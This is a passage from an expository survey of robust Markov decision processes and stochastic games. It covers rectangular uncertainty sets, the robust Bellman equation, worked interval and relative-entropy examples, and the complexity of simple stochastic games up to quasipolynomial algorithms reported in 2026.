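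The minimiser may choose any number from 0 to 1/2, but the maximiser may use only the powers 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When $\sqrt\lambda$ is one of these powers, the two sides are evenly matched and the value, scaled by $\lambda$, is close to 1/2. When $\sqrt\lambda$ is twice such a power, the maximiser has to pick a number that is too large or too small by a factor of 2, and the value is close to 4/9. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the value keeps swinging between the two, so it has no limit. This happens because of the gaps in the maximiser's action set. Bewley and Kohlberg's argument needs a finite list of polynomial inequalities that describes the action set, and no such list can describe infinitely many separate points. Jérôme Bolte, Stéphane Gaubert and Vigeral proved in 2015 that the limit exists for certain games with infinite action sets that polynomial inequalities can describe.

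## Uncertain probabilities become an opponent, 1963 to 2005

Operations researchers arrived at this kind of game from a different problem. They estimated the transition probabilities of their MDPs from records of past moves, and small errors in those estimates could change which strategy was best. Between 1963 and 2005 they moved from averaging over the possible errors to guarding against the worst one, and ended with an equation very close to Shapley's.

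### Priors, polytopes and intervals

Edward Silver, in an MIT report of 1963, treated the unknown probabilities as random quantities rather than as an opponent's choices. His planner starts with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities for each state and action, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed transition. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, object that Bayesian methods are hard to apply because they need perfect knowledge of the whole prior.

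Satia and Lave introduced the opponent in 1973. They assumed only that the transition probabilities lie in a given set, and looked for the strategy with the highest worst-case reward. They also kept the Bayesian model, and used the highest worst-case and highest best-case rewards as lower and upper bounds on the reward a Bayesian planner could get.

To find a fixed strategy's worst-case value, Satia and Lave picked one distribution from each state's set and solved linear equations for the resulting values. They then replaced each distribution with the worst one given those values and solved again, repeating until nothing changed. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objects that they never showed that this procedure converges. It does converge if the sets are polytopes. Nature's problem is then an ordinary MDP whose actions are the corner points. Every round lowers the value of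 some state and raises none, so none of the finitely many combinations of corners can recur, and the procedure stops.

Chelsea White and Hany Eldeib took up polytopic sets again in 1994, calling them imprecise transition probabilities. With a general polytope, finding nature's worst choice means solving a linear programme for every state and action in every round. Iyengar estimates that these early methods need at least an order of magnitude more computation than an ordinary MDP, and adds that their inventors did not say how to obtain the polytope.

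Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean used a simpler set in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), giving every transition probability and reward a lower and an upper bound. A strategy therefore has an interval of possible values in each state, and planners can compare strategies by the lower ends (the pessimistic criterion) or the upper ends (the optimistic one). For a fixed discount factor, their algorithms converge in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem.

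### Rectangular sets

Iyengar's paper came out in a journal in 2005, the same year as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar identified the condition that makes step-by-step reasoning valid against nature, and borrowed a name for it, rectangularity, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

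$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P(s,a).$$

Nature's choice for one state and action then places no limit on its choice for any other. Iyengar's definition also makes the choices at different times independent. Later authors treat the two kinds of independence separately. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), for instance, uses "rectangular" for independence across states and actions, and "static" or "dynamic" to describe nature's choices over time.

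Rectangularity can be a badly wrong assumption. Iyengar's example, taken from Epstein and Schneider, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The number of blue balls is unknown but lies between 15 and 45. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix. But rectangularity lets nature use a different mix for each announcement. It can choose 15 blue balls for the first, so that the ball is not green with probability 1/2, and 45 for the second, so that a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/75. The bet on red is then worth only 1/5.

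The loss is even greater in the two-road example. A rectangular nature chooses separately what happens on the left and on the right, so it blocks both roads, and the planner's guarantee falls from 1/2 to 0. The guarantee also falls to 0 in Grand-Clément's repeated version, where a planner with memory could otherwise guarantee about 4.29. Other kinds of set preserve such links between nature's choices but require more computation.

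### The robust Bellman equation

What rectangularity buys is an equation that treats one state at a time. Richard Bellman's equation for MDPs says that the value of a state is the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted value later. In the robust version, nature replies to each action with the worst distribution in its set:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

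Nature moves after seeing the planner's action, so a maximum of minimums replaces the matrix game in Shapley's equation. We assume each set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is closed, so that a worst distribution exists. Without this assumption, the argument below still works up to an arbitrarily small error.

The right-hand side is a contraction, much as in Shapley's proof. If the continuation values change by at most $d$, the expected payoff under each distribution changes by at most $\gamma d$, and so do nature's minimum over distributions and the planner's maximum over actions. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it.

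Two strategies show that the solution is the value of the game. The planner's strategy is a table $\sigma^*$ of the maximising action for each state, and nature's is a table $p^*$ of the minimising distribution for each state and action.

Suppose first that the planner follows $\sigma^*$. Whatever distribution nature picks, even if its choice depends on the history of play, the expected value of $r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ is at least $v(s_t)$. Adding up these inequalities over all steps, as in Shapley's proof, gives the planner at least $v(s_0)$. Now suppose nature follows $p^*$. For any action in state $s_t$, the expected value of $r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ is then at most $v(s_t)$. Randomising over actions only averages these values, so the planner gets at most $v(s_0)$, even if its choices depend on the history.

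The planner therefore needs neither memory nor randomisation, because the table $\sigma^*$ already attains the value. Randomisation helps on the two roads because it stops nature from matching its reply to the action. A rectangular nature chooses a separate reply for every action, so randomising does not help the planner, and it makes no difference whether nature sees the action before choosing.

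The argument never uses mixtures of distributions, so the sets need not be convex. Iyengar stresses this because a planner may want to guard against a short list of scenarios but not their mixtures.

### Static and dynamic nature

In the proof the planner's guarantee holds against a dynamic nature, which may change the probabilities at every step, while nature's own strategy $p^*$ is static. That is enough to show that the two kinds of nature are equally harmful. Write $f(\sigma,\tau)$ for the expected discounted payoff, as before. A static nature has fewer strategies than a dynamic one, and the lower value never exceeds the upper one, so

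$$v(s_0)\;\le\;\sup_\sigma\inf_{\tau\text{ dynamic}}f(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;\sup_\sigma\inf_{\tau\text{ static}}f(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;\inf_{\tau\text{ static}}\sup_\sigma f(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;v(s_0).$$

The first inequality is the planner's guarantee from $\sigma^*$, and the last is nature's from $p^*$. The two ends are equal, so all the terms are equal. The upper value against a dynamic nature lies between the second and fourth terms, so it also equals $v(s_0)$. Max-min therefore equals min-max, and nature gains nothing from being able to change its choice over time.

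The 2005 papers differ on which strategies the equality covers. Iyengar proves it for a planner who must use a stationary strategy, but says that such a strategy is not optimal against a static nature, because the planner could learn. Nilim and El Ghaoui also state the equality for strategies that vary with time. They are right for worst-case guarantees, and the chain above extends their result to strategies with memory. Under the fixed model $p^*$, no strategy earns more than $v(s_0)$, even if the planner learns $p^*$ perfectly. Learning helps when the true probabilities are more favorable to the planner than $p^*$, but that gain does not affect the maximin value.

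With a fixed finite horizon, static and dynamic natures can give the planner different values. Suppose a game lasts two steps and has one decision point, where nature either pays the planner 1 at once and returns to the same point, or pays nothing now and 3 at the next step before returning. A dynamic nature pays 1 at the first step and postpones payment at the second, so the game ends before the 3 is paid and the planner gets 1. A static nature must use the same probabilities at both visits. If it postpones payment with probability $q$ each time, the planner expects $2+q^2$, so nature does best with $q=0$, which gives the planner 2. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, with discounting, the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

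The choice between a static and a dynamic nature depends on how quickly the world changes compared with how often the planner returns to the same state. Iyengar compares two networks with uncertain delays. A driver who comes back to a junction has been away long enough for traffic to have changed, so a dynamic nature is reasonable. Data packets return to a router so quickly that the delays may not have changed. Nilim and El Ghaoui deliberately combine the two. They estimate the set as if the probabilities were fixed, which makes the statistics easier, and then solve the game against a dynamic nature because the recursion requires it.

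### Action a or action b

A small example with intervals illustrates the equation. From the start, the planner can take action $a$ or $b$. Play ends at the target or in the trap, and otherwise returns to the start.

| Action | Target | Trap | Back to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| $b$ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

With intervals, nature can find the worst choice for the planner greedily. It first gives every next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the states from worst to best, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next. No other choice is worse, because if probability could still be moved from a better state to a worse one, moving it would lower the payoff.

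For action $a$, the lower bounds for the target, trap and start are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 to assign. Nature first adds 0.2 to the trap, the worst state, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.3. It then adds the remaining 0.1 to the start, the next worst state. Nature therefore chooses (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The trap is worth 0, the target 1, and the start something in between, so the ranking of the states and nature's choice stay the same in every round.

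Under the reachability objective, a planner who always chooses $a$ reaches the target with worst-case probability $v$, where $v=0.4+0.3v$, so $v=4/7$, or about 0.571. Action $b$ gives 0.55, so $a$ is better. A planner who replaced the intervals by their midpoints (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) would also choose $a$, but would expect to succeed with probability 0.5/0.7, about 0.714.

If the planner instead receives 1 on arrival, multiplied by 0.9 for every step taken, always choosing $a$ gives $v=0.9(0.4+0.3v)$, so $v=0.36/0.73$, about 0.493. Action $b$ gives $0.9\times0.55=0.495$ and is now slightly better. A failed attempt with $a$ may end at the start, where the planner can try again, but discounting makes that second chance worth less. Action $a$ is better only when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $10/11$.

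The numbers below come from first setting the value at the start to 0, then applying the equation repeatedly. Each entry is the worst-case value of taking that action now and continuing with the best value from the previous round.

| Round | $a$, reachability | $b$, reachability | $a$, discounted | $b$, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4000 | 0.5500 | 0.3600 | 0.4950 |
| 2 | 0.5650 | 0.5500 | 0.4937 | 0.4950 |
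| 3 | 0.5695 | 0.5500 | 0.4937 | 0.4950 |
| 4 | 0.5709 | 0.5500 | 0.4937 | 0.4950 |

Under the reachability objective, $b$ is best with one step to go and $a$ is best from the second round on. In the discounted game, $b$ is best from the first round and the values stop changing immediately. A planner who plays $a$ once and then switches to $b$ gets 0.4937.

The optimistic criterion of Givan, Leach and Dean assumes that nature helps the planner. The same greedy procedure, run in reverse order, then gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). In the discounted game, the value of always choosing $a$ ranges from 0.493 to 0.740, while $b$ has the single value 0.495, so $b$ is better under the pessimistic criterion and $a$ is better under the optimistic one.

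### Reachability without the contraction

The reachability column converges, but the contraction proof does not apply to it because that proof needs $\gamma$ below 1. If we add a third action, "wait", which always leaves the planner at the start, the equation becomes $v=\max(0.4+0.3v,\;0.55,\;v)$, and every number from 4/7 to 1 solves it. The value is still 4/7, because waiting never gets the planner to the target. For interval models, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, start the iteration at 0 and prove that the values rise to the smallest solution, which is the right one. In the pessimistic case, round $n$ gives the highest probability of arriving within $n$ steps that the planner can guarantee, so the numbers never decrease or exceed the true value.

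The endpoints of the intervals also matter more for reachability than for discounted values. Suppose that an action succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 1 and otherwise returns the planner to the start. A planner who keeps trying arrives with probability 1. If the lower bound is 0 instead, nature can make every attempt fail, and the value drops to 0. With discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, the same change lowers the value only from about 0.08 to 0. If the interval excludes 0 but contains every positive probability, static and dynamic nature no longer give the same value. A static nature has to pick one positive probability, so the planner eventually arrives, whereas a dynamic nature can pick probabilities that shrink so fast that the planner's chance of ever arriving is close to 0.

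Tools for checking systems of this kind therefore restrict the intervals. He and Parker require a strictly positive lower bound for every possible transition, so nature can change how likely a transition is but not whether it is possible.

### Sets built from data

Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that interval matrices may represent statistical error very poorly and lead to very conservative strategies. Separate intervals don't capture which errors are likely to occur together, so nature can set several probabilities to the worst ends of their intervals at once.

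Their alternative, which Iyengar also uses, measures how surprising a candidate distribution is in view of the data. Let $q$ be the observed frequencies after $n$ trials of an action. The relative entropy of a distribution $p$ with respect to $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')},$$

which is 0 when $p=q$ and grows as the two move apart. The uncertainty set contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q)\le t$. To choose $t$, Iyengar relies on a standard result: for large $n$, if $p$ is the true distribution, $2nD(p\,\|\,q)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom one fewer than the number of outcomes. With three outcomes, the 95% point of that distribution is 5.99, so 100 trials give $t=5.99/200$, about 0.030.

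Nature's inner problem now has a formula. For continuation values $v$,

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le t}\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big[-\lambda t-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}q(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}\Big].$$

The right-hand side replaces the search over distributions on the left with a search for a single number $\lambda$, which bisection can find. Nature's worst distribution is proportional to $q(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$. It shifts probability smoothly from good states to bad ones, whereas under intervals nature gives the worst states as much probability as the intervals allow.

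A third kind of set is the L1 ball, which contains every $p$ for which the absolute differences $|p(s')-q(s')|$ add up to at most a radius $c$. Nature moves $c/2$ of probability from the best states to the worst one. By Pinsker's inequality, a relative entropy of at most $t$ implies an L1 distance of at most $\sqrt{2t}$, so the ball with that radius contains the relative entropy set. Iyengar offers this ball as an approximation that is easier to compute with.

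| Set | Nature's worst choice | Work per state and action, with $m$ next states |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | fill the worst states first | sorting, about $m\log m$ |
| L1 ball | move $c/2$ from the best states to the worst | sorting, about $m\log m$ |
| Relative entropy | reweight by $e^{-v/\lambda}$ | bisection, about $m\log(1/\delta)$ for accuracy $\delta$ |
| List of $K$ scenarios | try each one | $Km$ |
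| General polytope | a corner | a linear programme |

With known probabilities the work is $m$, the cost of taking one average.

The planner's best action can depend on the shape of the set. Suppose the intervals for $a$ are unknown, and that 100 trials of $a$ led 50 times to the target, 20 times to the trap and 30 times back to the start. Action $b$ is as before. With the 95% relative entropy set, nature picks roughly (0.40, 0.29, 0.31), and always choosing $a$ reaches the target with probability about 0.577, compared with 0.55 for $b$. The L1 ball has radius 0.245, so nature moves 0.122 of the probability from the target to the trap, and the probability of reaching the target with $a$ drops to about 0.539. The planner should now choose $b$, although the data and the nominal confidence level are the same.

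Convenient approximations can also make the set of models too small. Iyengar replaces relative entropy with the weighted squared distance $\sum(p-q)^2/q$, keeps the same limit $t$, and calls the result conservative. But the new set lies inside the old one, so the guarantee covers fewer models. For small errors, the squared distance is about twice the relative entropy, so with three outcomes and many trials, a nominal 95% set contains the true probabilities only about 78% of the time.

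When the set comes from data, rectangularity also makes the guarantee more pessimistic than the statistics require, though still valid. Nilim and El Ghaoui begin with a single condition on the likelihood of the whole transition matrix, which limits the total error across all its rows. They then project this set onto each row. Every row can now use the entire error allowance by itself, so nature can choose a matrix that the original condition excludes.

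### The price of robustness in two experiments

Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness requires practically no extra computation, but in Iyengar's timings the robust iteration was clearly slower than the ordinary one. On random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, both needed about 150 rounds, and the robust iteration took 8 to 9 seconds while the ordinary one took less than 5. With 2,000 states, the times were 650 and 136 seconds. The number of rounds stayed the same, so the whole difference came from solving nature's inner problem. Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary and the code unoptimised.

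In the same paper, Iyengar tested what the planner gains from a robust strategy, using problems in which the only decision is when to stop. He generated a random process, estimated its transition probabilities from a long simulated run, and compared the ordinary strategy for the estimated model with robust ones. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust strategy lost about 15% if the estimates were exactly right. In the worst case within the set, it earned more than two and a half times as much as the ordinary strategy. The worst-case comparison favours the robust strategy by design, because it uses the set for which that strategy is optimal. The size of the gap is still informative, and Iyengar suggests that it arises because the two strategies differ in only a few critical states.

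Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, applied the method to a problem where estimates were usually bad. Thunderstorm forecasts at the time had a false-alarm rate of 0.75, while the US aviation authority wanted at most 0.20, and a detection probability of 0.28, while it wanted at least 0.80. In their simulation, an aircraft must fly 360 nautical miles, and a predicted storm lies across the direct route. New weather information arrives every 15 minutes. In past data, a storm persisted until the next update in 80 out of 100 cases, and clear air turned stormy in 25 out of 100. The planner chooses the next waypoint after each update, and nature picks the storm probabilities from those that make the recorded counts likely enough.

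| Strategy | Delay, as a share of the direct flight |
|---|---|
| Avoid the storm zone altogether | 51.5% |
| Ordinary MDP, probabilities exactly right | 8.02% |
| Ordinary MDP, probabilities in error | at least 25.1% |

With errors in the probabilities, the robust strategy had almost 10% less delay than the ordinary MDP. Most of the improvement over current practice therefore came from planning with probabilities and updates, and a smaller part came from guarding against errors in the probabilities. The figures come from one simulated route with one storm, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about air traffic in general. Computing the robust strategy took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary one.

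The number of storms limits the method much more than nature does. Each storm is either present or absent, so $k$ storms give $2^k$ weather states. Nilim and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten storms.

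## Computing values when players take turns, 1992 to 2026

In a turn-based reachability game both sides have pure stationary optimal strategies, so a computer could in principle find the value by trying every pure stationary strategy. With two choices at each of 100 positions there are $2^{100}$ of these, too many to list. Faster methods have existed since the 1990s, but it was an open question from 1992 until November 2026 whether any method solves every such game in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

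### Condon's game

Anne Condon posed the question in 1992 for a simplified model she called the simple stochastic game. A token moves along the edges of a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to the maximiser, the minimiser or chance, and has two outgoing edges. The player who owns the current vertex chooses the edge, and at a chance vertex each edge is taken with probability 1/2. The game ends if the token reaches either of two further vertices, the target and the trap. The maximiser wants the token to reach the target, and loses if play never ends.

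The value of every vertex satisfies an equation that involves only its two successors $s'$ and $s''$:

$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max\{v(s'),v(s'')\} & \text{if the maximiser owns } s,\\ \min\{v(s'),v(s'')\} & \text{if the minimiser owns } s,\\ \tfrac12 v(s')+\tfrac12 v(s'') & \text{if chance owns } s,\end{cases}$$

with $v=1$ at the target and $v=0$ at the trap. Fair coins are less of a restriction than they seem. Three tosses produce a probability of 3/8, and two tosses produce 1/3 if one of the four outcomes means "toss again". Condon's decision problem asks whether the value of the starting vertex exceeds 1/2.

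### Answers that are easy to check

Condon showed that this problem is in both NP and coNP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one.

The certificate for a "yes" is a pure stationary strategy for the maximiser. Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP in which only the minimiser has choices. The checker solves this MDP to see whether the minimiser can bring the probability of reaching the target down to 1/2. The certificate for a "no" is a pure stationary strategy for the minimiser, and the checker solves the maximiser's MDP. Both players have optimal pure stationary strategies, so one of the two certificates always exists.

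The checker can solve the MDP by linear programming, which optimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. If the minimiser's choices are fixed, the programme is

$$\text{minimise }\sum_s v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ge v(s')\ \text{ and }\ v(s)\ge v(s'')$$

at the maximiser's vertices, with $v\ge 0$, the averaging equation at the chance vertices, and $v(s)$ equal to the value of the chosen successor at the minimiser's vertices. Linear programmes have had polynomial algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls that bound weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data.

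A slightly stronger result places the problem in UP and coUP, the classes in which each certificate is unique. If each step multiplies the continuation value by a factor just below 1, the game's equation has a unique solution by Shapley's contraction argument. The list of values can then serve as the certificate, because the checker substitutes it into the equation and no other list passes. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) describes this as the simplest proof of the result.

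A problem in both NP and coNP is probably not NP-complete, because if it were, NP and coNP would be the same class, which few computer scientists believe. But membership in both classes doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, since the algorithm would still have to find a certificate.

### When to stop iterating

The obvious way to find the values is to set every vertex to 0 at the start and apply the equation repeatedly. The numbers rise towards the true values, as they did for interval models, but the program needs a test for when they are close.

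Value iteration can change its estimate very little from one round to the next while the estimate is still far from the true value. Suppose a chance vertex leads to the target with probability 0.001, to the trap with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to itself. Its value is 1/2, but the first round gives 0.001, and each later round changes the estimate by less than that. A program that stops when the change is at most 0.001 therefore stops after the first round and returns 0.001.

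A second iteration from above solves the problem here. It starts at 1 and falls towards 1/2 while the first iteration rises, and the gap between them after $n$ rounds is $0.998^n$. After 3,451 rounds the gap is below 0.001, so the program can stop with a guarantee that its error is below 0.001 too.

But iteration from above can get stuck when the maximiser has an action that leaves the state unchanged, like "wait" in the interval example. If the only alternative reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails, the equation is $V=\max\{V,\tfrac12\}$, and the true value, 1/2, is the least of its solutions. Iteration from above starts at 1, which is also a solution, and stays there.

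The cause is an end component, a set of vertices in which the two players can together keep the token forever, whatever chance does. Under discounting, time spent in an end component lowers the maximiser's payoff. The reachability objective has no such penalty, so high estimates can persist in an end component because its vertices' values are computed from one another.

For MDPs, two groups removed this obstacle in 2014 by merging each end component into a single vertex. This works because the only player can move freely inside the component, so every vertex in it has the value of the best exit. With two players, merging can be wrong, even in a game with only two vertices.

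| Vertex | Owner | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | maximiser | go to $t$, or leave with a 0.5 chance of reaching the target |
| $t$ | minimiser | go to $s$, or leave with a 0.9 chance of reaching the target |

The minimiser should always return the token to $s$. The maximiser then has to leave eventually, so both vertices are worth 0.5. Iteration from below reaches these values in two rounds. Iteration from above stops at 0.9 for both vertices, because the two values are consistent with each other. If the minimiser's exit had a 0.2 chance instead, the minimiser would take it. The vertices would then be worth 0.5 and 0.2, so a program that merged them would be wrong.

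Edon Kelmendi, Julia Krämer, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger found a sound stopping rule for games in 2018. Their method keeps the vertices separate and lowers the upper bounds instead. In any end component that does not contain the target, the minimiser can refuse to leave, so play leaves only through one of the maximiser's exits. No vertex in the component can be worth more than the best of these exits, so the program can lower every upper bound in the component to that level. In the example, the best exit is 0.5, and the upper bounds drop from 0.9 to 0.5 in one step.

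In a large end component, the minimiser may be able to block the way to the best exit, so some vertices may be worth less than that exit. The program therefore uses the current lower bounds to predict which choices the minimiser will avoid, deletes those choices, and applies the reduction to the smaller end components that remain. The predictions improve as the lower bounds improve each round, and the upper and lower bounds converge.

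In 2020, Phalakarn, Takisaka, Haas and Hasuo lowered the upper bounds by computing the best routes through the whole graph at once, which avoided the search for end components. In 2023, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger extended the method to further objectives, including the long-run average.

A sound stopping rule ensures that the answer is accurate when iteration stops, but iteration can still be slow. Suppose a token must pass 30 chance vertices in a row, where heads moves it forward and tails sends it back to the start, before a final coin toss decides between target and trap. The game has 31 chance vertices, but the token needs on average $2^{31}-2$ tosses, about 2.1 billion, to get 30 heads in a row. Iteration needs a similar number of rounds.

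### Strategy iteration

An algorithm for turn-based games, related to Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp's 1966 algorithm for long-run averages, works with strategies rather than approximate values. For a reachability game, it has four steps.

1. Choose any pure stationary strategy for the maximiser.
2. Solve the MDP that this leaves for the minimiser, which gives a number $v(s)$ for every vertex.
3. At each of the maximiser's vertices where the other successor has a strictly higher number, switch to it.
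4. If there was a switch, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the two-vertex game, suppose the maximiser's first strategy is to move from $s$ to $t$. The minimiser always sends the token back, so both vertices get the value 0. Leaving is worth 0.5, so the maximiser switches to that. The minimiser's best reply now gives both vertices the value 0.5. No further switch helps, so the algorithm stops with the correct values.

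The numbers never fall from one round to the next. Under the new strategy, the expected old number at the token's position does not decrease during play, so the numbers could fall only if the token could follow a cycle forever without reaching the target. The old numbers would have to be constant on such a cycle, so it could not contain a strict gain or, therefore, a switch. This means the minimiser could already have used the same cycle against the old strategy, so the numbers there were already 0 and could not fall.

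When no switch is available, the numbers solve the game's equation and equal the true values. They cannot be higher, because the maximiser has a strategy that guarantees them, and they cannot be lower, because the true values are the equation's least solution.

The second half of this argument fails if the minimiser's strategy is improved in the same way. Suppose the minimiser starts by leaving from $t$. The maximiser's best reply is to go from $s$ to $t$, which makes both vertices worth 0.9. Returning to $s$ then also looks worth 0.9, so the minimiser sees no strict gain and stays at the wrong answer. Adding a tiny chance of stopping at each step, as Condon did, removes this asymmetry.

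The algorithm is usually fast, but in 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which the standard version takes exponentially many rounds. This version switches at every vertex that offers an improvement.

### Random choices and the square root

In 1995 Walter Ludwig proved a better bound for a randomised version. His algorithm picks one of the maximiser's $n$ vertices at random, keeps the current choice there and solves the rest of the game recursively. If switching the choice at that vertex brings no gain, the resulting strategy is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm switches and starts again from the improved strategy.

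The saving comes from vertices that one switch settles together. For each vertex $i$, let $w_i$ be the sum of all the vertices' values when the maximiser plays as well as possible while keeping the current choice at $i$. After a switch at $i$, the new strategy has a sum above $w_i$, and later strategies only improve on it. If another vertex $j$ has $w_j\le w_i$, the algorithm can therefore never return to the old choice at $j$. Since the algorithm picked $i$ at random, the number of vertices that remain unsettled is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-1$. The expected number of switches $T(n)$ is then at most the solution of

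$$T(n)=T(n-1)+1+\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}T(i),$$

which grows roughly like $e^{2\sqrt n}$. For $n=100$ this is about $5\times10^8$, compared with $10^{30}$ strategies. The growth is called subexponential because the exponent contains the square root of $n$ instead of $n$. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, sharpened the analysis of a randomised algorithm of this family and covered problems with more than two choices.

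### A fixed discount factor

Strategy iteration has a much better guarantee when $\gamma$ stays fixed. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that it is then strongly polynomial: the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the graph but not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, their bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

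$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The argument, slightly simplified, shows that strategy iteration permanently discards certain actions. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between the true values and what the current strategy guarantees. This shortfall is a discounted sum of the losses caused by the maximiser's individual actions, so at least one action in the strategy must by itself lose $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ or more. Any later strategy that uses this action also falls short by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta$. Each round of strategy iteration makes at least as much progress as a round of ordinary iteration, so the shortfall after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k\Delta$. Once $\gamma^k$ is below $1-\gamma$, the action cannot come back.

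At $\gamma=0.9$ this takes 22 rounds, so the algorithm permanently discards at least one action every 22 rounds and finishes after at most about $22m$ rounds. At $\gamma=1-2^{-n}$, the same bound is exponential in $n$. Discount factors this close to 1 are the ones that matter for reachability, because coin tosses can delay the token for an exponentially long time.

### Several games, one problem

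Discounted games and reachability games are nevertheless equally hard if the discount factor is part of the input. Suppose the rewards of a discounted game lie between 0 and 1. At step $t$, let the game stop with probability $1-\gamma$, and when it stops, send the token to the target with probability $r_t$ and to the trap otherwise. The probability of reaching the target is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

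the discounted payoff up to a fixed factor. So a program that solves reachability games also solves discounted ones.

In the other direction, one takes $\gamma$ so close to 1 that discounting hardly changes the probabilities, and rounds the result to the exact value. This works because, once both players have fixed pure stationary strategies, the values solve a linear system and are fractions whose denominators have only polynomially many digits. Two different fractions with denominators of at most $D$ are at least $1/D^2$ apart, so an approximation with an error below $1/(2D^2)$ identifies the right one.

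Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) showed that solving stochastic mean-payoff games, which are turn-based games with a long-run average objective, is as hard as solving simple stochastic games. This holds whether the rewards and probabilities are written in binary or in unary, where the number 1,000 takes up a thousand symbols. Unary input makes mean-payoff games without chance easier to solve, but it doesn't help when there are chance vertices, because a short chain of coin flips can produce an exponentially small probability.

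Daniel Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that stochastic parity games, stochastic mean-payoff games, turn-based discounted games and simple stochastic games are equivalent, in that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for the others. The reduction from stochastic parity games passed through several intermediate models until Berthon and colleagues found a direct one in 2025. It makes small additions to the graph to remove the priorities, the whole numbers that decide who wins. Roughly, each visit to a vertex gets a tiny chance of ending the game, in the target if the vertex's priority is even and in the trap if it is odd. This chance is much greater for small priorities than for large ones, so the smallest priority that keeps recurring almost always decides the result.

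### October 2026: quasipolynomial time

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI released a preprint that solves turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time. It belongs to a family of papers on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games that, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, give its bound as

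$$2^{O((\log (L+2))^2)}$$

operations on single bits, where $L$ is the length of the whole input. That is roughly $L$ to the power $\log L$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^{\sqrt L}$. With all hidden constants set to 1, a problem of size 10,000 takes about $10^{53}$ steps under the new bound and about $10^{87}$ under $e^{2\sqrt n}$.

The algorithm finds the vertices whose value is at least 0. It can compare values with any threshold $c$, because subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers every long-run average by $c$. Searching over thresholds and then rounding gives the exact values. The algorithm also covers simple stochastic games, since reachability is a special case of the long-run average.

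The OpenAI algorithms rely on the monotonicity of these games, which means that if the continuation value of one vertex rises, no other vertex's value falls. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), from the same month, achieves quasipolynomial time without using monotonicity. They treat the right-hand side of the game's equation as a black box $f$ that takes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one per vertex, and returns another such list. They assume only that $f$ is a contraction in the sense of Shapley's proof, and look for its fixed point $x^*$.

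A single evaluation of $f$ gives less information than one might hope. Let $i$ be the coordinate in which $x$ is furthest from $x^*$. Then

$$|f_i(x)-x_i^*|\le\gamma\max_j|x_j-x_j^*|<|x_i-x_i^*|,$$

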